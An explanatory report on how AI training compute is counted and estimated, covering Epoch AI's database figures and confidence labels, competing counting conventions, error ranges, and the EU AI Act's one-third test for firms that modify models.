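Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but says the exact numbers are uncertain, so a firm can trust the ranking more than the figures. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI chose to put more work into the later training of a smaller model, because later training gave better returns at the time and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more good training data than OpenAI had.

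### Why newer models have no figure

In the database copy from about May 2026, the compute column is blank for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 to 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 to 3.1, though the list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.

Epoch AI's general explanation for these gaps is that its database depends on what companies and others make public. It doesn't appear to have explained them model by model. Such gaps are not new. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a compute figure.

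The reasons for not estimating the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from benchmark scores probably apply to the newer models too. Most of these can do extra computation while answering, and all were released longer after the Llama 3 models on which the curves are based. A benchmark estimate would be easy to calculate for any of them, but it would probably be too high by an unknown amount. A firm that has to set its own limit from the number is safer with a blank than with such an estimate.

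## What different sources count as training compute

Two training-compute figures for the same model can differ and both be correct, because their publishers count different things. The difference was small when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, co-written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. A figure for pre-training alone was therefore at most a tenth too low. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, for generating training text with other models, and for large models used to train smaller ones. Counting these can nearly double the total.

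### Epoch AI's training-compute column

According to Epoch AI's guide to estimation, the training-compute column covers pre-training, including the pre-training of any existing models the developer used as components. Fine-tuning has its own column. Staff treat a stage as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it is clearly a separate phase that starts from a trained model.

Epoch AI's other documents define the column differently. *Records*, the guide to the columns, defines it as "pretrain + finetune", as does Epoch AI's older database guide. In the article with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI likewise says it adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data (training data written by a model).

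Epoch AI's published definitions allow two different compute figures for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K2 further. If Epoch AI's staff treated the further training as fine-tuning and recorded it separately, the main column would contain only Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If they added the further training to that figure, the column would contain 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A firm can't always fix this by adding the two columns, because at least 449 of the 709 models with a named base model had no fine-tuning figure in late November 2026. The training-time column differs in scope from both. Epoch AI includes every stage the developer ran, including reinforcement learning, but excludes the time spent training a previously published base model. For a fine-tuned model, multiplying training time by the number of chips therefore gives only the later part of the compute.

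### The Commission's two definitions

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways in the annex to its guidelines, and a developer may need both for the same model.

The narrow definition, which covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", applies to ordinary general-purpose models. The cumulative definition applies to models with systemic risk, and to any model whose developer is working out whether it falls into that category. A developer therefore compares the narrow count with 10^23 FLOP and the cumulative count with 10^25 FLOP.

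The cumulative definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. The recital covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. As a general rule, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

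The compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the cumulative total if the public can't access the data, and this includes the compute for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

The Commission also lists compute that providers need not include in the cumulative total:

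- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data, which help only through what the staff learn from them
- training the parent model, or teacher, in distillation
- training helper models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
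- recalculating activations to save memory

These exclusions should also apply to the narrow count. The Commission requires the cumulative total to include all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so compute outside that total can't be part of the narrow count. But "need not" makes the exclusions optional, so two developers can both follow the guidelines even if only one includes the compute used to train its teacher model.

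The Commission exempts compute used to generate public synthetic data because nobody may be able to distinguish that data from other public data. On a literal reading, though, a developer could lower its model's total, sometimes substantially, by publishing the synthetic data it generated. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of its pre-training compute, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

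### Models built from other models

Developers often reuse parameters from earlier training, for example by averaging several models into one or starting a new run from an old model. The Commission includes the compute used to train these parameters in the cumulative total, but doesn't explain how to count it when the models share part of their training history.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 on each of two specialised versions, and averages the two. Counting the base model once gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the full history of each version gives 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once, which seems right because the developer performed those operations only once.

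Erben and colleagues depart further from the Commission's rule when a developer uses several finished models to start a mixture-of-experts model. If ten models were each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule would give 10^26 FLOP for the combination. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25. They argue that such a combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

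The Commission's rule on reused parameters appears only under the cumulative definition, which causes a problem at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Quantisation, for example, compresses a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely, which can take almost no training. If only that step counted, a quantised copy of a very large model could fall below the threshold.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a note on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, avoids this result. According to the note, the guidelines count the original model's compute for both quantised and distilled versions. This is sensible for quantised versions, because they keep the original's parameters, but counting it for distilled versions is hard to reconcile with the annex, which lets providers leave out the compute used to train the parent model.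 That compute would count towards a distilled model only if the model also started from the parent's parameters.

Llama 3.2 1B is a difficult case because Meta pruned it from a larger model before distilling it. Its own training took at most about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, by a count of operations. If the larger model was Llama 3.1-8B, including its training would raise the total to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 threshold. The Commission added nothing for a larger model in its estimate for Model H, which is probably Llama 3.2 1B. But that estimate was meant to illustrate the hardware formula, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would decide a real case.

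### Other proposals for counting

Erben and colleagues propose a single definition that includes compute by default. A developer asks two questions about each use of compute:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

The compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question matters because data made for one model at one point in its training is of little use to any other model, whereas a developer can reuse a general dataset many times.

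Erben and colleagues test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. They count the self-play because the games depended on how well the system played at the time.

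By the same reasoning, they leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whereas the Commission counts it when the data is private. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it, but they don't want a rule to treat a company that generates its data differently from one that buys it. The argument for counting it is that synthetic data can improve a model a great deal, so a total that excludes it is a poorer measure of what the model can do.

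They treat distillation less consistently. They exclude the compute for training the teacher but include the compute for generating its predictions for the student (the smaller model). Yet if the teacher doesn't change during the student's training, a developer can store its predictions and reuse them for another student. By the reusability test, these predictions would look much like ordinary synthetic data.

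The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published its own rules before the Commission did. Its *Issue Brief* leaves out recomputation and discarded versions of a model, as the Commission's rules do. It treats separately trained models as one only if the developer has trained them together at some stage, so a chatbot and its separate safety filter count as two models. It has no rule for synthetic data or for running a teacher model.

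These proposals also differ on how much a developer can ignore. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that companies' figures might not be comparable because there is no standard method for counting training compute. Erben and colleagues agree that no standard method covers all types of model and training.

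The submission also asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count, arguing that developers can't trace which generated text ends up in the final training data. The final guidelines partly resolve this, because a developer that counts its discarded samples doesn't need to know which ones it kept. But a developer that buys data, or generates it through another company's closed model, may know how many tokens it received without knowing how many active parameters the model used to produce them.

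### One model under each convention

Suppose a developer trains a dense student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also has a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens. The teacher generates 2.5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and produces predictions for another 2 trillion tokens of the student's training data. In reinforcement learning, the student generates 4 trillion tokens of answers and trains on a quarter of them. The developer also uses 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP on failed runs.

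The table gives all amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP, counting the usual two operations per parameter per token for running a model and six for training it.

| Use of compute | Spent | Epoch AI | Commission, narrow | Commission, cumulative | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | No rule |
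| Running the teacher for predictions | 1.6 | 0 | 0 or 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning: writing answers | 0.8 | 0 or 0.8 | 0 or 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning: training on answers | 0.6 | 0 or 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training the teacher | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **38.0** | **6.0 to 7.4** | **6.6 to 9.0** | **11.0** | **8.4 to 9.0** | **6.6 to 11.0** |

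The developer's chips performed 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but most of them don't count under any of the conventions. The largest uncounted item is the teacher's training, even though the student benefits from it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

The model is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only under the Commission's cumulative definition or the most inclusive reading of the Frontier Model Forum's rules. The cumulative result depends on whether running the teacher counts, because the Commission excludes training a teacher but doesn't mention running one. The teacher's predictions are private, model-generated data that improve the student, so the compute used to generate them probably counts. Without it, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

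### What remains ambiguous

The biggest open question about the narrow definition is whether generating answers during reinforcement learning "directly contributes" to parameter updates. The update is impossible without the answers, and the developer generates them for that purpose. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase and count generating answers as training compute. They belonged to a pool of experts that advised the Commission on the guidelines, although their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

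The annex suggests that generating data does not count as a direct contribution. The Commission deals with it separately, and only under the cumulative definition, a rule that would be largely unnecessary if generation already counted. A cautious developer would still include the compute used to generate the answers when checking whether its model is above 10^23 FLOP. For most large models this makes no difference, since pre-training alone exceeds that threshold.

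Epoch AI lets staff estimate training compute from chip-hours or from the operations in parameter updates. For reinforcement learning, chip-hours normally include the time the model spends writing answers, but a count of update operations leaves out that work. Two rows in Epoch AI's database can therefore cover different work even if the developers trained their models in the same way.

The sources also differ on whether to count discarded answers. The Commission's rule on discarded samples suggests counting all the answers, including those the developer never trained on. Erben and colleagues allow developers to exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update, which would reduce the 0.8 in the table to 0.2. But they count all the computation behind AlphaGo Zero's moves, including the positions the system explored and rejected, so they may not intend the exclusion to cover discarded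 answers.

The Commission's distinction between discarded samples and failed experiments is also unclear. A developer that keeps 10 of 100 samples counts the compute for all 100, but if it keeps none, the work looks like a failed experiment and none of the compute counts. A developer that keeps one sample out of a million could in principle have to count the compute for the whole million.

Reward models raise the same question as teachers, since the Commission excludes the compute for training them but doesn't mention the compute for running them. Some newer uses of models are even harder to classify. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks, tools and scoring criteria. Developers also use models to filter and improve existing data, and it isn't obvious when this becomes synthetic data generation.

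### Using a database figure in a legal test

If the database listed the example model at 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure would be correct by Epoch AI's definition. But a reader who compared it with the 10^25 threshold would conclude that the model was 40% below the threshold, when its cumulative total is 10% above it. For a firm applying the one-third test, the incomplete figure is safer because it gives a lower limit, 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.7 × 10^24.

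Before using the database figure in the legal test, both readers need to check the row's notes for the stages the figure covers and for any base model. They then need to look in the developer's own documents for synthetic data and reinforcement learning that the figure leaves out. If the developer doesn't say how much compute these took, the figure is at best a minimum for the cumulative total.

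## How large the errors are

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to most rows in its database. Each label stands for a range around the published values that staff are 90% confident contains the true values. The narrowest range extends a factor of three in either direction. The European Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so a figure with the best label can still miss that standard by a wide margin.

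| Standard | Error allowed | Typical basis | Range around 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's margin | 30% | Provider's best judgement | 3.5 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Confident | 3 times, up or down | Reported, or calculated with little guesswork | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times, up or down | An important detail is missing | 5.0 × 10^23 to 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | About 31 times, up or down | Main inputs are themselves estimates | 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

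### What a label covers

Epoch AI's staff can label a row Confident even if they had to assume the chips' utilisation, because Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical for language models. The medical model MedBERT is an example of the Likely label, since its number format is unknown and could change the result fourfold. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* lists a further label, Unknown, for models that staff know too little about even to speculate.

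The label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it may not describe the compute figure. A developer might report its training compute exactly but say only that it used "trillions" of tokens. If staff then recorded a rough dataset size, the row could get a poor label even though its compute figure is exact. Epoch AI says compute is typically the least certain of the three, so the label often does describe it, but a reader has to check the notes to be sure.

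Epoch AI redefined the three labels as 90% ranges in June 2024, after many of the rows had been added. In its older guide, the labels described how many assumptions staff had made. Its changelog doesn't mention a review of existing labels, so some older ones may still reflect the earlier definitions.

The range a label allows can also be much wider than the evidence for a particular model suggests. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP describes the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, but gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If "speculative" means the same there as in the database, the label allows a range of 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The top of that range is about nine times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

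Ranges for individual models would be more useful, but few database entries include them. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student report from the University of Calgary, found compute figures for 1,379 models in the database files of March 2026, but lower bounds for only 26 and upper bounds for only 41. A newer dataset on developers' computing capacity, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), includes a 90% range for its estimates.

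### What the 30% margin requires

Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A provider that reports 10^25 FLOP must believe that the true total is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The margin applies to all the errors combined. If the true numbers of tokens and parameters are 20% and 15% above the provider's figures, the true total is 38% above the estimate, which is outside the margin.

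The Commission requires the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, but not to prove the error margin, attach a probability to it or have an outsider check it. Under this wording, a provider whose estimate turns out to be 40% off hasn't necessarily broken the rule, though it would find that hard to argue without a record of its reasoning.

To show why providers need a margin, the Commission gives the example of an estimate made before training has finished, a problem that developers face. But the annex also covers the thresholds for downstream modifiers, so the margin presumably also applies when a modifier estimates the original model's compute. A modifier whose only evidence is a figure labelled Likely can't reasonably judge that figure to be accurate to within 30%.

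At most 38% of the models in the database could meet the standard, because the rest have no compute figure. The labels don't show how much lower the real share is, because the label Confident can cover both a developer's exact total and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's guide to the columns also doesn't list the number of models under each label.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP gives some idea of how large the errors are for the largest models. Epoch AI labels nine of the figures high-precision. One of these is a preliminary figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and the figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 depend partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk. The other six, 18% of the list, come from a reported total or from parameters and dataset size, so they are the most likely to be within 30% of the true values.

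The share may be higher among popular open-weight models. Wang and colleagues treat the FLOP figures in their two better-documented tiers as accurate, and those tiers contain about half of the repositories they sorted. They don't say whether "accurate" means within 30%.

An estimate from chip-hours can fall outside the margin solely because the assumed utilisation is wrong. Malik's profile includes 61 models with a recorded utilisation that counts only useful operations. The average is 37%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points and a range of 17 to 56%. An estimator who knows the chip-hours and peak speed exactly and assumes 40% utilisation will be within the margin only if the true rate was between 28 and 52%. If utilisation follows a bell curve with that average and spread, about 70% of runs fall in that range. Developers may be more willing to publish a good utilisation rate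 than a bad one, in which case the share would be lower.

### From a label to a probability

If the database lists a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk, a reader can use the label to calculate the chance that the true value is above the threshold.

The calculation treats the error as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the published one. The true value is then as likely to be more than double the published figure as less than half of it. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. If a label allows an error of r times in either direction, the standard deviation is

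σ = log10(r) / 1.645

For a published figure P and a legal threshold T, the chance that the true value is above the threshold is

1 − Φ(log10(T / P) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The threshold is twice the published figure, and the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301.

| Label | r | σ | 0.301 / σ | Chance of being above 10^25 |
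|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.290 | 1.04 | 15% |
| Likely | 10 | 0.608 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.907 | 0.33 | 37% |

The same formula gives the chances for other published figures.

| Published figure (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

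If a model's published compute figure equals the threshold divided by its label's factor, there is a 5% chance that its actual compute is above the threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that figure is 3.3 × 10^24 for Confident, 1.0 × 10^24 for Likely and 3.2 × 10^23 for Speculative.

These percentages depend on several assumptions, including the shape of the curve. Epoch AI specifies only how much of the probability lies inside each range. If that probability were spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, with 5% beyond each end, the chances for the 5 × 10^24 model would be 22%, 36% and 41%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for the Confident label.

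The calculation also assumes that the label describes the compute figure and that staff judged the figure's range correctly. Small models are more common than very large ones, so if staff didn't allow for that, the chance that a model is above the threshold is lower than calculated.

The published figure must also count the same operations as the law. Suppose the database lists a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP but omits later training stages that make up a fifth of the legal total. The best estimate of that total would then be 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP. For a figure rated Confident, the chance that the legal total exceeds 10^25 FLOP would rise from 15% to 24%.

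The published figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Likely label in a database copy from about May 2026 implies a 70% chance that the true value is above the threshold, while the Speculative label in Epoch AI's guide implies 64%. For GPT-4 to fall below the threshold, the product of the leaked chip count, training time and utilisation would have to be more than double the true value. A reader who trusts the leak can reasonably put the chance well above 70%, so the evidence in the notes deserves more weight than the label.

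### Checking the ranges against later evidence

No systematic test of the ranges appears to be public. To run one, a researcher would take the figures and labels from a dated copy of the database, wait for developers to disclose the real totals, and count how many fell inside the ranges. If the ranges are right, about 90% of the totals should. But the developers of the models with the least certain estimates are the least likely to disclose anything, so the test would mostly cover models whose compute is easier to estimate.

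Later disclosures have replaced a few estimates, though the clearest examples are inputs to training compute rather than totals. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. The old figure, which staff had inferred from Amazon's Project Rainier deployments, was 1.8 times the new one. The early estimate of Kimi K3's active parameters was less than half the true number. Both errors are within a factor of three, but neither estimate was a labelled compute figure.

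Epoch AI's test of benchmark-based estimates is closer to a real check because it compared the estimates with known training compute. All seven published results were within a factor of ten, which fits the Likely range. Only five were within a factor of three, whereas the Confident range should contain about nine in ten. Seven results are too few to settle the question, especially since four are for Llama 3 models.

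Revisions are harder to trace. The database records when staff last modified each row but not what they changed, and Epoch AI's changelog covers definitions and presentation rather than individual figures. The number of models with a compute figure rose from 1,379 in March 2026 to 1,429 in late November, but these totals don't show how many existing figures staff corrected.

Comparing Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 with the database copy from about May 2026 gives a few examples.

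| Model | List (FLOP) | Database copy (FLOP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 25% lower |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.9 times as high |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | No figure in the copy |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | No figure in the copy |

These aren't strictly two versions of one table, since staff had kept some benchmark-based estimates out of the database. The new figure for GPT-4.5 is also an estimate. If it is right, the old one was outside a Confident range but inside a Likely one. The unchanged figure for GPT-4 isn't evidence of accuracy, because OpenAI has never disclosed that model's training compute.

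Independent estimates of the same model's training compute are rare because so many publishers copy Epoch AI, and those that exist vary widely. Google's own figure for the 2017 Transformer is 3.3 times Epoch AI's, just outside a Confident range, though Google's is probably less accurate. The Commission's figure for Model H is ten times the result of counting operations.

Epoch AI's older guide describes spot checks and a procedure for correcting mistakes, but gives no error rate. Reviewers compare a new entry with similar models and others from the same year, but don't have to repeat the whole calculation. This should catch absurd values, but could easily miss a wrong figure of a typical size.

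Developers' disclosures are an imperfect standard to test against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and concludes that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging several estimates for the same model reduces random errors, such as one estimator rounding a token count up and another rounding it down, but it doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share.

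For n estimates with the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the estimates' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging four independent Confident estimates on a logarithmic scale narrows the range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.7. If ρ is 0.5, the range narrows only to a factor of 2.4, and adding more estimates cannot bring it below 2.2. Copies of one figure have a ρ of 1, so averaging them does not narrow the range.

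Utilisation is an obvious source of shared error. If estimators all assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, while the true average was the 37% in Malik's profile, their estimates would be about a third too high on average. The number format can also cause a shared error. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI notes that its starting point for the H100 could represent 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers or 25% with 8-bit numbers. An estimator who combined the 8-bit peak speed with 50% utilisation would double the result, and would repeat the mistake for every model trained that way.

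Other shared errors make the figures too low. The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out attention for every model. The database also has little information on later training stages. According to Malik, its column for post-training compute had an entry for just one model in March 2026. As developers put more compute into those stages, figures that cover only pre-training will fall further below the legal totals. These underestimates may partly cancel overestimates from other causes, but nobody can count on that for a particular model.

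Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they added up the training emissions of 5,227 models. They put the theoretical error at 5 to 15% for the best-documented tier, 40 to 70% for the middle one and 90 to 150% for the worst. They then weighted a typical error for each tier by its share of total emissions:

(10% × 0.33) + (55% × 0.60) + (120% × 0.07) ≈ 45%

The team puts the uncertainty of the total at about 40%. This figure comes from adding the errors as if they all pointed in the same direction. If they were independent, many would cancel and the total would be much more certain. The caution makes sense because the team often had to fill gaps in the hardware and efficiency data with assumptions that apply to many models at once.

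Epoch AI designed its database for studying trends, where random errors in hundreds of figures largely cancel. The compute figures in the March 2026 files range from 40 FLOP to 5 × 10^26, and a threefold error barely affects a trend across 25 orders of magnitude. A firm that needs the figure for one original model cannot average out that model's random error, and any bias shared across the figures affects it too.

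## The European one-third test for firms that modify a model

The European Commission's one-third test indicates whether a firm that further trains another company's model becomes a provider itself. The test's fallback threshold is low enough that a firm below it rarely needs a database.

### The rule and its fallbacks

The AI Act doesn't contain this test. One of its recitals notes that firms may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission filled the gap in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its July 2025 guidelines. It counts a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative sign of such a change is

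M > C / 3

M is the compute used for the modification, and C is the compute used to train the original model. Both are measured under the Commission's narrow definition for ordinary models and its cumulative definition for models with systemic risk. M is more than a third of C exactly when it is more than a quarter of the combined total, M + C. The second form is useful when a company announces what share of the training it did itself.

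If the firm can't be expected to know C, for instance because the original model's provider hasn't passed it on, the firm should estimate it. A fallback threshold applies only if the firm can't estimate C either. The last column below converts each fallback threshold into rented H100 time, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Original model | Fallback threshold | Equivalent in H100 time |
|---|---|---|
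| With systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) | 2.3 million chip-hours, about $4.7 million |
| Any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) | 23,000 chip-hours, about $47,000 |

The Commission made the test relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, since a fixed limit would catch modifiers of large models first. When a firm trains all of a model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out, so the limit depends only on how many tokens the original developer trained the model on. A firm may add 5 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion, but only about 670 billion to a model of the same size trained on 2 trillion.

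The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly and to involve a lot of new data. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of such a large change. The Commission offers no measurements to support setting the threshold at a third.

### Whether the 2025 text is still current

The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025 and shows no amended version. A July 2026 note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, which could make a reader think the Commission has replaced them.

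The first of the law firm's dates is exactly a year late, so it is probably a mistake. The April date is harder to explain, but the 10^23 FLOP threshold Mayer Brown describes matches the 2025 text. The note also summarises the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, and lists no changes concerning modifiers. The July 2025 text therefore appears to be current. The Commission has said it may amend or withdraw the guidelines, so a firm should check the download page again before a large training run.

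Some of the cross-references in the text are wrong. Paragraph 67, for example, refers to the criterion "set out in paragraph 60", but the criterion is in paragraph 63.

### How much legal weight the test has

The guidelines don't bind courts. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively and that each case needs its own assessment.

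A court could disagree with the one-third fraction, and also with the premise that the Act's duties for general-purpose models extend to firms that modify them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, note that the Act's article on when other firms become providers covers changes to high-risk AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. The best support for including modifiers is recital 109, which limits the duties "in the case of a modification or fine-tuning" to the modification itself. A court could read this as covering only the original developer's later changes. Hacker and Holweg think the broader reading is much stronger, partly because the original developer often doesn't know that somebody else has fine-tuned its model. Under the narrow reading, nobody would be responsible for the risks that the fine-tuning added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026)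 traces the uncertainty to the Act's failure to define clearly what an AI model is.

A firm can also become a provider without using much compute, in ways the one-third test does not cover. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on somebody else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. This is their view, not the Commission's. A company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, which has separate duties.

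### The duties on each side of the line

A firm that passes the one-third threshold with an ordinary model has a provider's duties only for what it changed. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the firm releases the modified model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, the Commission exempts it from preparing technical documentation and appointing a representative, but the firm still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

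The consequences are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the firm has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission limits the ordinary duties to the modification, but doesn't repeat that limit for these additional duties.

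The firm must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. For a planned run, that could be before training starts. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the firm estimated it.

### Why a firm below the fallback needs no database

Let T be the line that normally defines the original's class, either 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP. The fallback is T / 3. If the original really is above its line, then

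C > T, and therefore C / 3 > T / 3

The fallback can never be higher than a third of the original model's true compute, so a firm that stays below it would also pass the full test. An estimate of the original's compute can only raise the firm's limit.

Public figures therefore matter only to firms whose own compute is above the fallback. For them, overestimating the original model's compute is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the estimate is twice the true figure, a firm just under its supposed limit has used almost two thirds of the original's compute. If the estimate is three times the true figure, the firm has used almost as much as the original developer did. A firm that underestimates may stop training too early or take on paperwork it doesn't need, but it won't miss a duty.

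A cautious firm would therefore use the low end of an estimate's range. With Epoch AI's confidence labels, that means dividing the published figure by the label's factor (3, 10 or about 31) and then taking a third. The result exceeds the fallback only if the published figure is large enough.

| Label | Published figure needed, ordinary original | Published figure needed, original with systemic risk |
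|---|---|---|
| Confident | above 3 × 10^23 FLOP | above 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Likely | above 1 × 10^24 FLOP | above 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Speculative | above 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | above 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

GPT-4's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, labelled Likely, is far too low to help. Dividing it by ten and then by three gives 7 × 10^23, about a fifth of the fallback. For most closed models with systemic risk, a cautious reading of the database gives a firm no more room to modify a model than it would have without the database. The database is more useful for open-weight models, although a firm that has the parameter and token counts can calculate the figure itself, which is better than relying on any label.

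### When the fallback is too high

The argument fails if the original model's training compute is below the threshold for its class, which can happen because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk for reasons other than compute. Suppose it designates a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 1.7 × 10^24, but the fallback is 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that modified the model using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be under the fallback, although it had used half as much compute as the original developer. As the guidelines are written, the firm could still rely on the fallback if it couldn't know or estimate the original figure, but not if the figure was in the developer's technical report.

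The same thing can happen at the lower threshold, because the Commission accepts that a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may exceptionally be general-purpose. Llama 3.2 1B could be such a model. Its own training took at most 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP by a count of operations, and a third of that is 2.2 × 10^22, below the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22.

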